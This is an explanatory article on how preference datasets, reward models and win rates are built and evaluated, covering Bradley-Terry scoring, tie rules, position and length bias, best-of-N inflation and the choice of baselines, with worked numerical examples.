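# Evaluating reward models and preference datasets with win rates and prompt sensitivity tests

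## Preference data, reward models and what is being evaluated

Preference-based evaluation measures language models by comparing their answers. Many requests, such as one for a clearer explanation or a better opening line, have no answer key, so a person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use large collections of these picks to rank language models. They also use them to train reward models, which score answers automatically, and to check whether those scores are reliable.

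### One record and its uses

A preference dataset is a collection of records, each containing a prompt (the user's request), two answers and an annotator's choice between them. For example, a user asks a chatbot what armed robbery is. One language model replies with a single formal sentence (A), and another replies with several chatty paragraphs that include a story about a corner shop (B). An annotator reads both and marks A as the better answer.

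If someone is deciding which of the two language models to deploy, those are the candidate models, and the record counts as one win for the candidate that wrote A. A candidate's win rate is roughly its proportion of wins over a set of prompts.

A developer trains a reward model on prompts, pairs of answers to them, and a record of which answer in each pair was preferred, ignoring who wrote the answers. Training adjusts the model until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score.

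The record can also serve as a test item if the reward model was not trained on it. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure behind RewardBench, a widely used test set. The reward model scores the prompt with A and the prompt with B separately, and the item counts as a win if A's score is higher.

An annotator's choice is the measurement when the record is used to compare candidates, but it is the answer key when the record is used to test a reward model. In that test, a sound reward model is marked wrong if the annotator chose carelessly.

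### Who supplies the labels, and what they can choose from

Paid annotators are the most obvious source of preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 samples, each labelled by three to five independent annotators. Annotators needed work experience in software engineering to label programming samples and a relevant degree to label science samples. Each annotator rated one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declared neither valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification.

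The scale has no option for a tie, but the dataset contains ties because the team averages the three annotations that agree most with each other and rounds the result. If two annotators find the second answer slightly better (+1) and one finds the first slightly better (−1), the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0. A tie therefore means that the annotators disagreed mildly. The team also discards samples on which even the three closest annotations lie more than two points apart, so the published labels show less disagreement than the original annotations did.

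In another dataset, MultiPref, the annotators themselves marked the ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the dataset as 10,461 comparisons, each with two annotations from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. After filtering by length, about 26 percent of the annotations are ties. The paper's experiments exclude ties from both training and testing, which is common practice but removes the pairs that people found hard to separate.

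Votes from users are a cheaper source. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare the answers of two models. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 comparisons between comments on the forum site Reddit. Its preferences are inferred from votes that users cast for another purpose, not from direct choices between two comments. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other and still ended with the higher score. The timing matters because an older comment has had longer to collect votes.

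An LLM judge is a language model that compares or rates answers in place of a human. Wang and colleagues point out that two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, rely on GPT-4 as a judge. They object that the judge's accuracy limits the quality of the data, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to answer like it.

Some labels don't record anyone's preference. For part of RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues pair correct program code with a version that contains a bug, and they label the correct version as the winner. Such labels are much harder to dispute, but they cover only differences that someone can introduce deliberately or verify.

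Labels also vary in form. Besides a bare choice, a tie or a graded preference, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, list separate ratings, where each answer gets its own score (one to five stars, say), and full rankings of several answers. Two annotators may use the stars differently while agreeing on which answer is better, and a model trained to reproduce the stars learns that inconsistency, even though ratings look more informative than choices. Ratings can be converted into pairs by letting the higher score win, but this loses the size of the difference unless the dataset stores it separately.

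A label is a judgment, whatever its source and form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some of the influences on it: the instructions, the annotator's culture, time pressure, and a liking for longer answers or for confident ones even when they are wrong. Two sensible people could disagree about the armed robbery record without either making a mistake.

### From a label to a score

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and one complete answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. In the common design that Xiao and Zhu describe, the reward model is built from an existing language model. The network processes the prompt followed by the answer, and the score is a weighted sum of the numbers it computes at the last position. Because the prompt is part of the input, changing its wording can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

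The labels contain no scores, only winners. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item one strength score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores. For one pair of answers to the same prompt:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and A wins with probability 0.73; a difference of 3 raises this to 0.95. (The same formula can rank whole models, with one score per model in place of one per answer.)

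Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded winner. With scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so training adjusts the scores more in the second case. The formula has no outcome for a tie, and in its plain form it treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang and colleagues leave tied samples out of training and use a scaled version of the penalty that gives more weight to stronger preferences.

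This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, so scores of 2.0 for an answer about armed robbery and 5.0 for an answer about soup do not show that the soup answer is better. Likewise, if rewording a prompt raises A from 2.0 to 5.0 and B from 1.0 to 4.0, both scores rise by 3.0 but the predicted preference stays the same. Studies of the effect of wording have to use the order of the answers or the gap between their scores.

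*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sorts reward models into three classes, and the design just described is the scalar kind. An implicit reward model is a language model trained directly on preference pairs, and the probabilities it assigns to an answer serve as the score. A generative reward model writes text to reach its verdict, and *RMGAP* includes LLM judges in this class. The names overlap in ordinary usage. The difference that matters for testing is that an LLM judge works from written instructions about how to judge, whereas a scalar reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer, and its standard of judgment comes from its training data.

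### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Write $y_i^{+}$ for the preferred answer in pair $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ for the rejected one. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > r(x_i, y_i^{-}) \,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Take five pairs in which the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score comes to +2.1, +0.3, −0.1, +1.4 and −2.5. Three of the five are positive, so the accuracy is 60 percent. The near miss of −0.1 costs as much as the blunder of −2.5. Random scores would reach 50 percent on average.

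Because the inequality is strict, equal scores count as an error. This hardly ever affects a scalar reward model, whose scores have many decimal places, but an LLM judge that rates each answer separately from 1 to 10 will often give both the same score. Such a judge can fall below 50 percent accuracy even if it is no worse than chance at telling the answers apart. Some evaluators give half a point for a tie instead, so readers need to know which rule applied to compare a judge fairly with a scalar model.

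### Three things that can be at fault

A disappointing result could be due to the candidate model, the reward model or judge, or the dataset, but reports usually name only one of them.

A candidate may have a low win rate because its answers are poor, because the LLM judge is biased against its style, or because the prompts come from a subject in which it is weak but which its likely users don't care about. An improved win rate can also be hard to interpret. Developers often train a candidate using a new reward model, measure its win rate and credit the improvement to the reward model. Lambert and colleagues observe that this tests the reward model only indirectly. The training method and the judge also affect the result.

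Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the code samples alone, and it did poorly on the coding parts of two established test sets. On one of them, JudgeBench, it reached 54.8 percent, not far above guessing. The training data's annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while only correctness decided the labels in the test sets. Wang and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a possible explanation but have not proved it. If they are right, the reward model had learned what its annotators valued, and the low scores do not by themselves show that it was bad at code.

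A dataset can also make a reward model look better than it is. According to the same team, the preferred answers in RewardBench's mathematics items put the result in a typeset box, while the rejected answers put it after an "Answer" heading. A reward model that prefers boxed results would score very well on these items without checking any arithmetic.

Some researchers use a reward model to audit a dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model quite often scored the rejected answer above the preferred one in existing datasets, and treats those pairs as possibly mislabelled. This is a sensible way to find records worth rereading, but the disagreement alone can't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong. That takes evidence from outside the pair, such as judgments from new annotators or a fact that someone can check.

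### The prompt and the judging instructions

The wording of two different texts can influence a verdict. The prompt is the user's request, which both answers respond to. The judging instructions tell the annotator or the LLM judge what to decide and how to reply. Practitioners often call both "the prompt", because an LLM judge receives the instructions, the user's request and the two answers as one long text. As a result, "sensitive to the prompt" can describe either of two unrelated findings.

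In the armed robbery record, the prompt is the question about armed robbery, while the judging instructions might be "pick the better answer" or "pick the answer that is easier to understand". B could easily win under the second instruction, even though the prompt and both answers are unchanged. Human annotators depend on such instructions as much as LLM judges do. For example, annotators who labelled the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference were told to penalise any answer in the wrong language.

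When the prompt changes, the candidates may write different answers, so a changed verdict could come from the answers or from the judge. To test the reward model or judge, an evaluator therefore keeps the answers fixed and changes only the prompt. Zhou and Li do this on a large scale. Each item in their test set has four fixed answers in different styles and twelve prompts, made up of one written to suit each answer and two paraphrases of each of those. An evaluator who is testing the candidates instead lets them answer each new prompt, and then has to allow for the judge's effect on the verdict.

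### When the verdict should change

A reward model's preference between two answers should change when new wording changes what the user needs, but not when it only paraphrases the request. Zhou and Li build their test set on this distinction. In their version of the armed robbery item, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, highly formal answer. Another is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one. A reward model that picks the formal answer for both prompts is not sensitive enough to the prompt, while one that switches to the casual answer for a paraphrase of the legal prompt is too sensitive.

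The amount of text that changes in a prompt does not indicate how much a reward model's ranking of answers should change. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) studies how reward models score one-word answers to prompts asking for the greatest, best or worst thing ever. Replacing "greatest" with "best" should not affect the ranking of "love" and "cruelty", but replacing "best" with "worst" should reverse it, even though each edit changes only one word.

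A rewording test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. A context test adds information or a stated need that may justify a different verdict. Both tests apply to either kind of text, as these invented examples show.

| Text that changes | Rewording test | Context test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "What is armed robbery?" becomes "What does armed robbery mean?" | The user adds that the explanation is for teenagers |
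| Judging instructions | "Pick the better answer" becomes "Choose whichever answer is better" | "Pick the answer that a 14-year-old would follow more easily" |

The table's columns are less distinct than they look. "Define armed robbery" leans towards one exact sentence and "Explain armed robbery" towards several paragraphs, though the two seem to be paraphrases. A judge that switched from B to A between them would arguably be right. Zhou and Li filter their paraphrases with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and inspect a random fifth of the items by hand. Such a measure would probably treat these two prompts as equivalent, so it is worth checking the wording behind a reported inconsistency before calling it a fault.

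Neither test is much use alone. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always scores the formal answer higher would pass every test that rewords the prompt. Given the same two answers for the legal prompt and the workshop prompt, it would rank them correctly for exactly one of the two prompts, a pairwise accuracy of 50 percent.

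## What a win rate is and how it is computed

Strictly defined, a candidate model's win rate is the probability that a judge prefers its answer to the opponent's. The judge can be one annotator, a pool of annotators or an LLM. The probability is an average over prompts, weighted by how common they are, over the different answers each model may give to the same prompt, and over the different choices the judge may make between the same two answers.

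### The definition and the estimate

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the candidate's answer and $z$ for the opponent's. The win rate is

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \mid x}\big[\,P(y \text{ beats } z \mid x)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the judge picks $y$ over $z$. The three expectations average this probability over the prompts and over the possible answers from the candidate and the opponent, each weighted by how often it occurs.

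Suppose the candidate answers the armed robbery prompt with one formal sentence 70 percent of the time and with chatty paragraphs the other 30 percent. The opponent always gives the same answer. The judge prefers the formal sentence to the opponent's answer with probability 0.8, and the chatty version with probability 0.4. The candidate's win rate on this prompt is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If its win rate on a prompt about soup is 0.44 and the two prompts are equally common, its overall win rate is 0.56. If three quarters of users send the armed robbery prompt and the rest send the soup prompt, the overall win rate is 0.62, although neither model has changed.

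In practice the evaluator draws $n$ prompts, collects one answer from each model, and asks the judge for a verdict on each pair. The estimate is the average of the verdicts,

$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. (How far such an estimate may lie from the true value depends on the sample size.) An LLM judge can also return a probability, which then takes the place of the 1 or 0. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, works this way. It has a fixed set of 805 prompts, and at the time of the paper GPT-4 Turbo served as the opponent and also as the basis of the judge.

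Dubois and colleagues point out properties that make a win rate easy to interpret. It lies between 0 and 100 percent. If the two models trade places, the new win rate is 100 minus the old one. A model compared with itself gets 50 percent, so the natural measure of an advantage is the distance from 50, called the preference margin δ. Several common ways of handling ties and biased judges break one of these properties.

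### Why this number and not another

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that an evaluation based only on preference data must use a form of win rate. This rules out alternatives such as the average reward-model score or the share of prompts on which the candidate usually wins. Their argument rests on two conditions that they impose on such an evaluation.

Preference-consistency is a condition on the simplest case, where there is one prompt, one fixed candidate answer and one fixed opponent answer. If the judge prefers the candidate's answer with probability $p$, the evaluation must equal $h(p)$, where $h$ is some strictly increasing function. An answer the judge is more likely to prefer must therefore get a higher score, but the score needn't be the probability itself. Average answer length fails this condition because a model could score well by writing long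 answers that the judge dislikes.

Prevalence-consistency requires that if a candidate behaves like one model 70 percent of the time and like another 30 percent of the time, its evaluation equals 0.7 times the first model's plus 0.3 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. The armed robbery calculation above has this form, since 0.68 is the 70/30 mixture of 0.8 and 0.4. Scoring a candidate by the share of prompts on which it usually wins violates the condition. On that prompt alone, a model that always writes the formal sentence would get 1 and one that always writes the chatty version would get 0, but the 70/30 mixture would also get 1 instead of the required 0.7.

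Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \mid x}\big[\,h\big(P(y \text{ beats } z \mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

The proof breaks the prompts and both models' answers down into single cases, each consisting of one prompt and one pair of answers. By prevalence-consistency, the evaluation must be a sum over these cases, weighted by how often each occurs. By preference-consistency, the value of each case must be $h(p)$. Setting $h(p) = p$ gives the ordinary win rate.

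The choice of $h$ can change which candidate ranks higher. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and candidate P wins with probability 0.6 on both, while candidate Q wins with probability 0.99 on one and 0.15 on the other. The ordinary win rate puts P ahead, 60 percent to 57. If $h$ is instead the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, Q is ahead with an average of 1.43 to P's 0.41. Both evaluations satisfy the theorem, so a developer who prefers the ordinary win rate needs some further reason, such as being able to read it directly as a frequency.

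If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge correctly, the log-odds of a win are the difference between two reward scores. Averaging them gives the candidate's mean reward minus the opponent's, and the opponent's mean is the same for every candidate. The log-odds version therefore ranks candidates by mean reward, which makes that ranking one of the permitted evaluations. But real preferences may not fit the model. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Bradley-Terry then requires A to beat C with probability 0.778, but a group of annotators may prefer A to C at a different rate. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that when the model does hold, every choice of $h$ has the same best possible candidate, one that always writes a highest-scoring answer. This result doesn't help rank P and Q, because neither is the best possible candidate.

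The argument's preference-consistency condition is hard to reject, but its prevalence-consistency condition is more debatable because it rules out any special concern for bad cases. A hospital choosing a chatbot may care mostly about the worst 5% of its answers, and a measure of those answers does not average over mixtures in the way prevalence-consistency requires. The hospital's goal is reasonable, but the condition excludes it. The hospital could express only part of its concern by choosing an $h$ that heavily penalizes low probabilities, because each case would still contribute separately to the average.

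The theorem also takes the judge's preferences as given. If the judge likes long answers, a win rate that rewards length satisfies the two conditions. The theorem doesn't specify which prompts or opponent to use, and the choice of opponent can change which of two candidates looks better. Zhang and Ranganath treat the prompts and both sources of answers as the user's decision, and the judge as part of the setting where preferences are collected. They explicitly limit their claim that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter to preference data alone. Someone who can run a program against its tests can use those results as well.

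The theorem gives a practical reason not to test a candidate on stored answers. Developers sometimes check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in each pair of an existing dataset. Zhang and Ranganath explain that this check can mislead because a round of training may improve the model's ordering of two stored answers while making it more likely to write a bad answer that the dataset doesn't contain. Its accuracy on the stored pairs then rises while its win rate falls. This objection doesn't apply to using pairwise accuracy to test a reward model, because a reward model scores answers that something else has written.

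### Ties

The definition above has two outcomes, but judges often find two answers equally good. Suppose that 100 comparisons produce 45 wins for the candidate, 20 ties and 35 losses. Three rules for the ties are in use:

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Candidate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win to each side | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% | 45% |
| Dropped | 45 / 80 | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Counted as losses | 45 / 100 | 45% | 35% |

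A reader who assumes that 50 percent means equality would therefore conclude from the same judgments that the candidate is ahead or behind, depending on how ties are counted. Counting ties as losses makes a win rate harder to interpret, because the two models' figures add up to 80 instead of 100, and a model compared with itself would score below 50 whenever the judge declared a tie. The figure shouldn't be compared with 50, but it is still meaningful as the share of prompts on which the candidate was strictly better. That share is useful to someone who finds switching models expensive and wouldn't switch for a tie.

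Splitting ties and dropping them always put the same model ahead, but dropping them exaggerates the lead. If a share $t$ of the comparisons are ties, the margin after dropping them is the split margin divided by $1 - t$. Here 20 percent are ties, so the margin grows from 5 points to 5 / 0.8 = 6.25. With 12 wins, 80 ties and 8 losses, splitting gives a win rate of 52 percent and dropping gives 60. The 60 percent is correct for the prompts on which the judge had a preference, but a user who sends all kinds of prompts would rarely notice a difference between the models.

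Counting a tie as half a win for each answer fits the definition of a win rate best, because it treats both answers as equally likely to win. Dropping ties excludes some prompts based on their verdicts, so the result no longer describes the original set of prompts.

The company Cohere splits ties. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its language model of that name, gives the formula

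$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and then chose "much better" or "slightly better" in either direction, or "tie". The formula counts strong and weak preferences alike. Cohere found that a win rate computed over the full five-point scale ranked the models in the same order, and kept the scale because it made annotators more confident in their choices. The evaluation used about 800 prompts, and an average of 65 annotators contributed to each run. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, Command A reached 50.4 percent on general prompts, 51.4 on reasoning and 46.8 on code. A rate near 50 percent could come from annotators who split evenly or from annotators who called nearly everything a tie, so it helps to publish the number of ties next to the rate.

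A fourth possibility is to break ties with a second criterion, as Cohere did in a safety comparison in the same report. A panel of LLM judges picked the safer of two answers, or the better-written one if both were equally safe. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe answers more often than Command A when each model was rated separately (80.0 percent against 70.4 percent), but it won only 26.4 percent of their direct comparisons. Cohere explains that quality decides the comparison when both answers are safe, and that Claude often refused in general terms where Command A engaged with the question. The 26.4 percent is a valid win rate for a mixture of safety and quality, but anyone who reads it as a measure of safety alone would rank the two models in the wrong order.

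### The order of the answers

A judge may favour an answer because of its position, such as by tending to pick the first one. If the candidate always comes first, this position bias inflates its win rate. The easiest remedy is to randomise the order, as AlpacaEval does for its LLM judge and Cohere does for its human annotators. Neither model then benefits systematically, though position still affects individual verdicts.

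Judging every pair twice, once in each order, shows how often the order decides the winner. A pair is consistent if the same answer wins both times. If whichever answer is shown first wins both times, the verdicts reflect only the judge's bias toward that position. The evaluator can count an inconsistent pair as half a win for each model or discard it.

Neither averaging the two orders nor discarding inconsistent verdicts recovers the win rate an unbiased judge would give. If a judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula and the candidate's answer deserves a lead of 1 point, the candidate would win with probability 0.73 without position bias. If the first position is worth 2 extra points, the candidate wins with probability 0.95 when its answer comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 0.61, which is too close to 0.5. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge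 is consistent only 29 percent of the time, and the candidate wins 88 percent of those consistent cases, which is much too high. Averaging treats the two models symmetrically, but the bias still hides part of the judge's real preference. Discarding keeps only the cases in which the real preference was strong enough to overcome the bias or chance produced the same winner twice.

Discarding inconsistent pairs also unintentionally changes the mix of prompts that the win rate describes. Suppose a test has 50 conversational prompts and 50 coding prompts. The judge is consistent on 45 of the conversational pairs, and the candidate wins 30 of them. Code is harder to judge, so only 15 pairs are consistent, and the candidate wins 5. If each inconsistent pair counts as half a win, the candidate gets 65 percent on conversation and 45 percent on code, or 55 percent overall. If inconsistent pairs are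 discarded, it wins 35 out of 60, or 58.3 percent, and coding prompts make up only a quarter of the test instead of half.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this procedure in *Probing Preference Representations*, the paper that introduces a reward-model benchmark called MRMBench. To compare the language models that they had trained with different reward models, they judged each pair in both orders and discarded the inconsistent ones. Their win rate is

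$$\frac{\text{consistent wins}}{\text{all pairs} - \text{discarded pairs}}$$

The formula excludes discarded pairs but keeps ties in the denominator without credit, which counts them as losses. For example, if 30 of 130 pairs are discarded and the other 100 divide into 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses, the candidate's win rate is 45 percent and its opponent's is 35 percent. Huo and colleagues apply the same formula to all their models, so comparisons among those models are reasonable as long as ties and discards are about equally frequent for each. These percentages are not comparable with figures from Cohere's formula.

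### Length and style

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a bias towards a feature of the answers themselves, of which length is the best-studied. Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer either in as much detail or as concisely as possible, and measured their AlpacaEval win rates. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3 percent when told to be detailed and 22.9 percent when told to be concise. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, rose from 15.7 to 24.4 percent just by being wordier.

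Their remedy is to estimate how much length contributes to the verdicts and subtract it. They ask what the win rate would be if the candidate's answers were as long as the opponent's. To answer, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt:

$$P(\text{candidate wins} \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(m + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + g_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula and $m$ is the candidate's general strength relative to the opponent. $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The term $g_x$ accounts for some prompts being harder than others for these models. Because the tanh function levels off, a further increase in the length difference matters less when the difference is already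 large.

The adjusted win rate sets $\Delta_x$ to zero and averages the predictions over the $n$ prompts:

$$W_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \sigma(m + g_x)$$

Suppose the candidate's answers are always one standard deviation longer, $\phi$ is 1, $m$ is 0.2, and all prompts are equally hard, so that $g_x$ is zero. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the unadjusted prediction is σ(0.96), or 72 percent. Without the length term it is σ(0.2), or 55 percent, so most of the candidate's advantage came from length. Because the length term is zero for equal lengths and changes sign when the models swap places, a model's adjusted win rate against itself is still 50 percent, and the two models' adjusted win rates still add up to 100 percent.

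A developer could also exploit the regression by shortening the model's answers on prompts where it does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and discount them. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a weak penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the strength terms before the length term.

After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates shrank from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the opponent's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and climbed 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is encouraging but not decisive, because a test of it gave a p-value of 0.07 and Chatbot Arena's voters may also favor long answers.

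In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the Arena's rankings. In this version, the chance of a win depends on the difference between two models' strengths and on differences in answer length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together, so a model gets less credit for votes that its style can explain.

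Such adjustments have since become routine on public leaderboards. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices that controls for length, formatting and loading time. *Arena-Rank*, the public code from LMArena, the later operator of Chatbot Arena, includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models on Chatbot Arena sounded more expressive than older ones, and they extend the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

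Each of these controls assumes that the feature isn't part of what makes an answer good. That is easy to accept for loading time if the aim is to compare the text, but it is only partly true for length and formatting. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a concise answer may leave out something the user needed. Cohere reports that its annotators particularly valued Command A's ability to follow requests for a certain format or style, and an adjustment for formatting could remove some of that deserved credit. An adjusted win rate is also a prediction about answers that nobody wrote. If GPT-4 had been made to write twice as much, the extra text might have been useful or just padding, and the regression can't be used to determine which. It seems best to report both the raw and adjusted win rates. The raw rate describes what this judge chose, and a large gap between the two suggests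 that style strongly influenced its choices.

### Win rates from reward-model scores

A reward model can take the judge's place, and it is much cheaper than annotators. Give it each prompt with the candidate's answer and again with the opponent's, and let $d_i$ be the candidate's score minus the opponent's on prompt $i$. (Any arbitrary amount added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out in this difference.) The scores imply a win rate, but in two versions:

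$$W_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,d_i > 0\,] \qquad\qquad W_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_i}}$$

The count version of the win rate is the share of prompts on which the candidate scores higher. The probability version converts each score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability and averages those probabilities.

The count and the average probability can point to different winners. Suppose the score differences on four prompts are +0.2, +0.1, +0.3 and −4. The candidate scores higher on three of the four, so the count gives a win rate of 75 percent. The corresponding probabilities are 0.55, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.02, which average about 42 percent. The average is lower because it reflects the size of each difference, and the candidate's three leads are small while its one loss is large.

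The count and probability versions both fit the definition of a win rate, but they assume different judges. The count version assumes a judge who always picks the higher score, however small the lead. The probability version assumes a judge who picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, like a crowd of annotators who split almost evenly when the lead is 0.1.

The count version is the right one when the reward model will be used to choose, for example, which of two answers a user sees, because a lead of 0.1 produces the same choice as a lead of 4. It is also safer when only the order of the scores can be trusted. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the count at 75 percent but raises the probability version from 42 to 64 percent. A reward model trained with a different penalty, or an LLM judge that gives marks from 1 to 10, may use a scale unrelated to the Bradley-Terry formula, which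 would make the probability version arbitrary. The judge's marks will often tie, however, and the count version as written treats ties as losses.

The probability version better predicts how often people would prefer the candidate, provided that the scores are calibrated. An evaluator can check calibration on labelled pairs kept out of training. Among pairs whose scores differ by about 1, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time. If they prefer it only 60 percent of the time, the evaluator should shrink the score differences before converting them to probabilities.

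Either version can be worthless if the reward model that computes it also helped to choose the candidate's answers. The clearest case is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. If N is 4 and the opponent is a single new answer from the same language model, each of the five answers is equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer beats the new one 80 percent of the time, assuming no ties. In general, the count version equals N/(N + 1), which is 94 percent for N = 16. This result doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, and even one that scored answers by alphabetical order would produce it.

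In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-N sampling to three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As N grew, the average of the score used to select the answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. An evaluator comparing such candidates therefore needs a judge that was not used to select the answers or, on problems like these, the answer key.

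## How the choice of opponents and prompts changes a win rate

A win rate is an average over opponents and over prompts, and the evaluator chooses both. A different choice can reverse the ranking of two candidates even if every answer and every preference stays the same.

### Three models, three leaders

Suppose a judge compares three models on the same prompts. A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and C beats A 55 percent of the time. Preferences that form a cycle like this are called intransitive. If each model's win rate is the average over its two opponents, B ranks first with 55 percent, even though it loses most of its direct comparisons with A, which has 52.5 percent. C is last with 42.5 percent.

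Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, the baseline. Here each choice of baseline produces a different leader (a model gets 50 percent against itself):

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 55% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% | A, B, C |
| C | 45% | 70% | 50% | B, C, A |

The win rate against a mixed pool of opponents is a weighted average of these rows. B is ahead of A if the three models are equally common in the pool, but A is ahead if C makes up less than about 29 percent of it. Adding a few models similar to C to a leaderboard would therefore raise B relative to A.

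Which row to use depends on the decision. A developer who uses B and is considering switching to A needs the direct comparison, which favours A. Someone who wants to know how a model performs against a range of other models can use the average, though that range is usually whatever models the evaluator happened to include.

### Fitting one strength score per model

Plain averages also mislead when models face different opponents. Suppose models X and Y have never been compared directly. X has won 38 percent of its comparisons, all against a strong opponent, and Y has won 73 percent, all against a weak one. If the strong opponent beats the weak one 88 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives the strong opponent a score of 1, the weak one −1, X 0.5 and Y 0. It predicts that X would beat Y 62 percent of the time, even though Y has the much higher win rate.

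With many models, a computer searches for the scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ that make the recorded results most probable. If model $i$ has beaten model $j$ in $w_{ij}$ comparisons, it maximises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \,\ln \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Reward-model training maximises the same kind of sum. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the best-fitting scores have in common. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, then for every model $i$

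$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for the model, and the right side is its actual number of wins. A model that faced stronger opponents needs a higher score to account for the same number of wins.

A leaderboard can score models without comparing every pair. With 130 models there are 8,385 pairs, and few would have enough votes on their own. But the comparisons must link all the models, directly or through other models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) states this condition formally. If no comparison links two groups of models, each group's scores have their own arbitrary zero point and can't be compared with the other group's.

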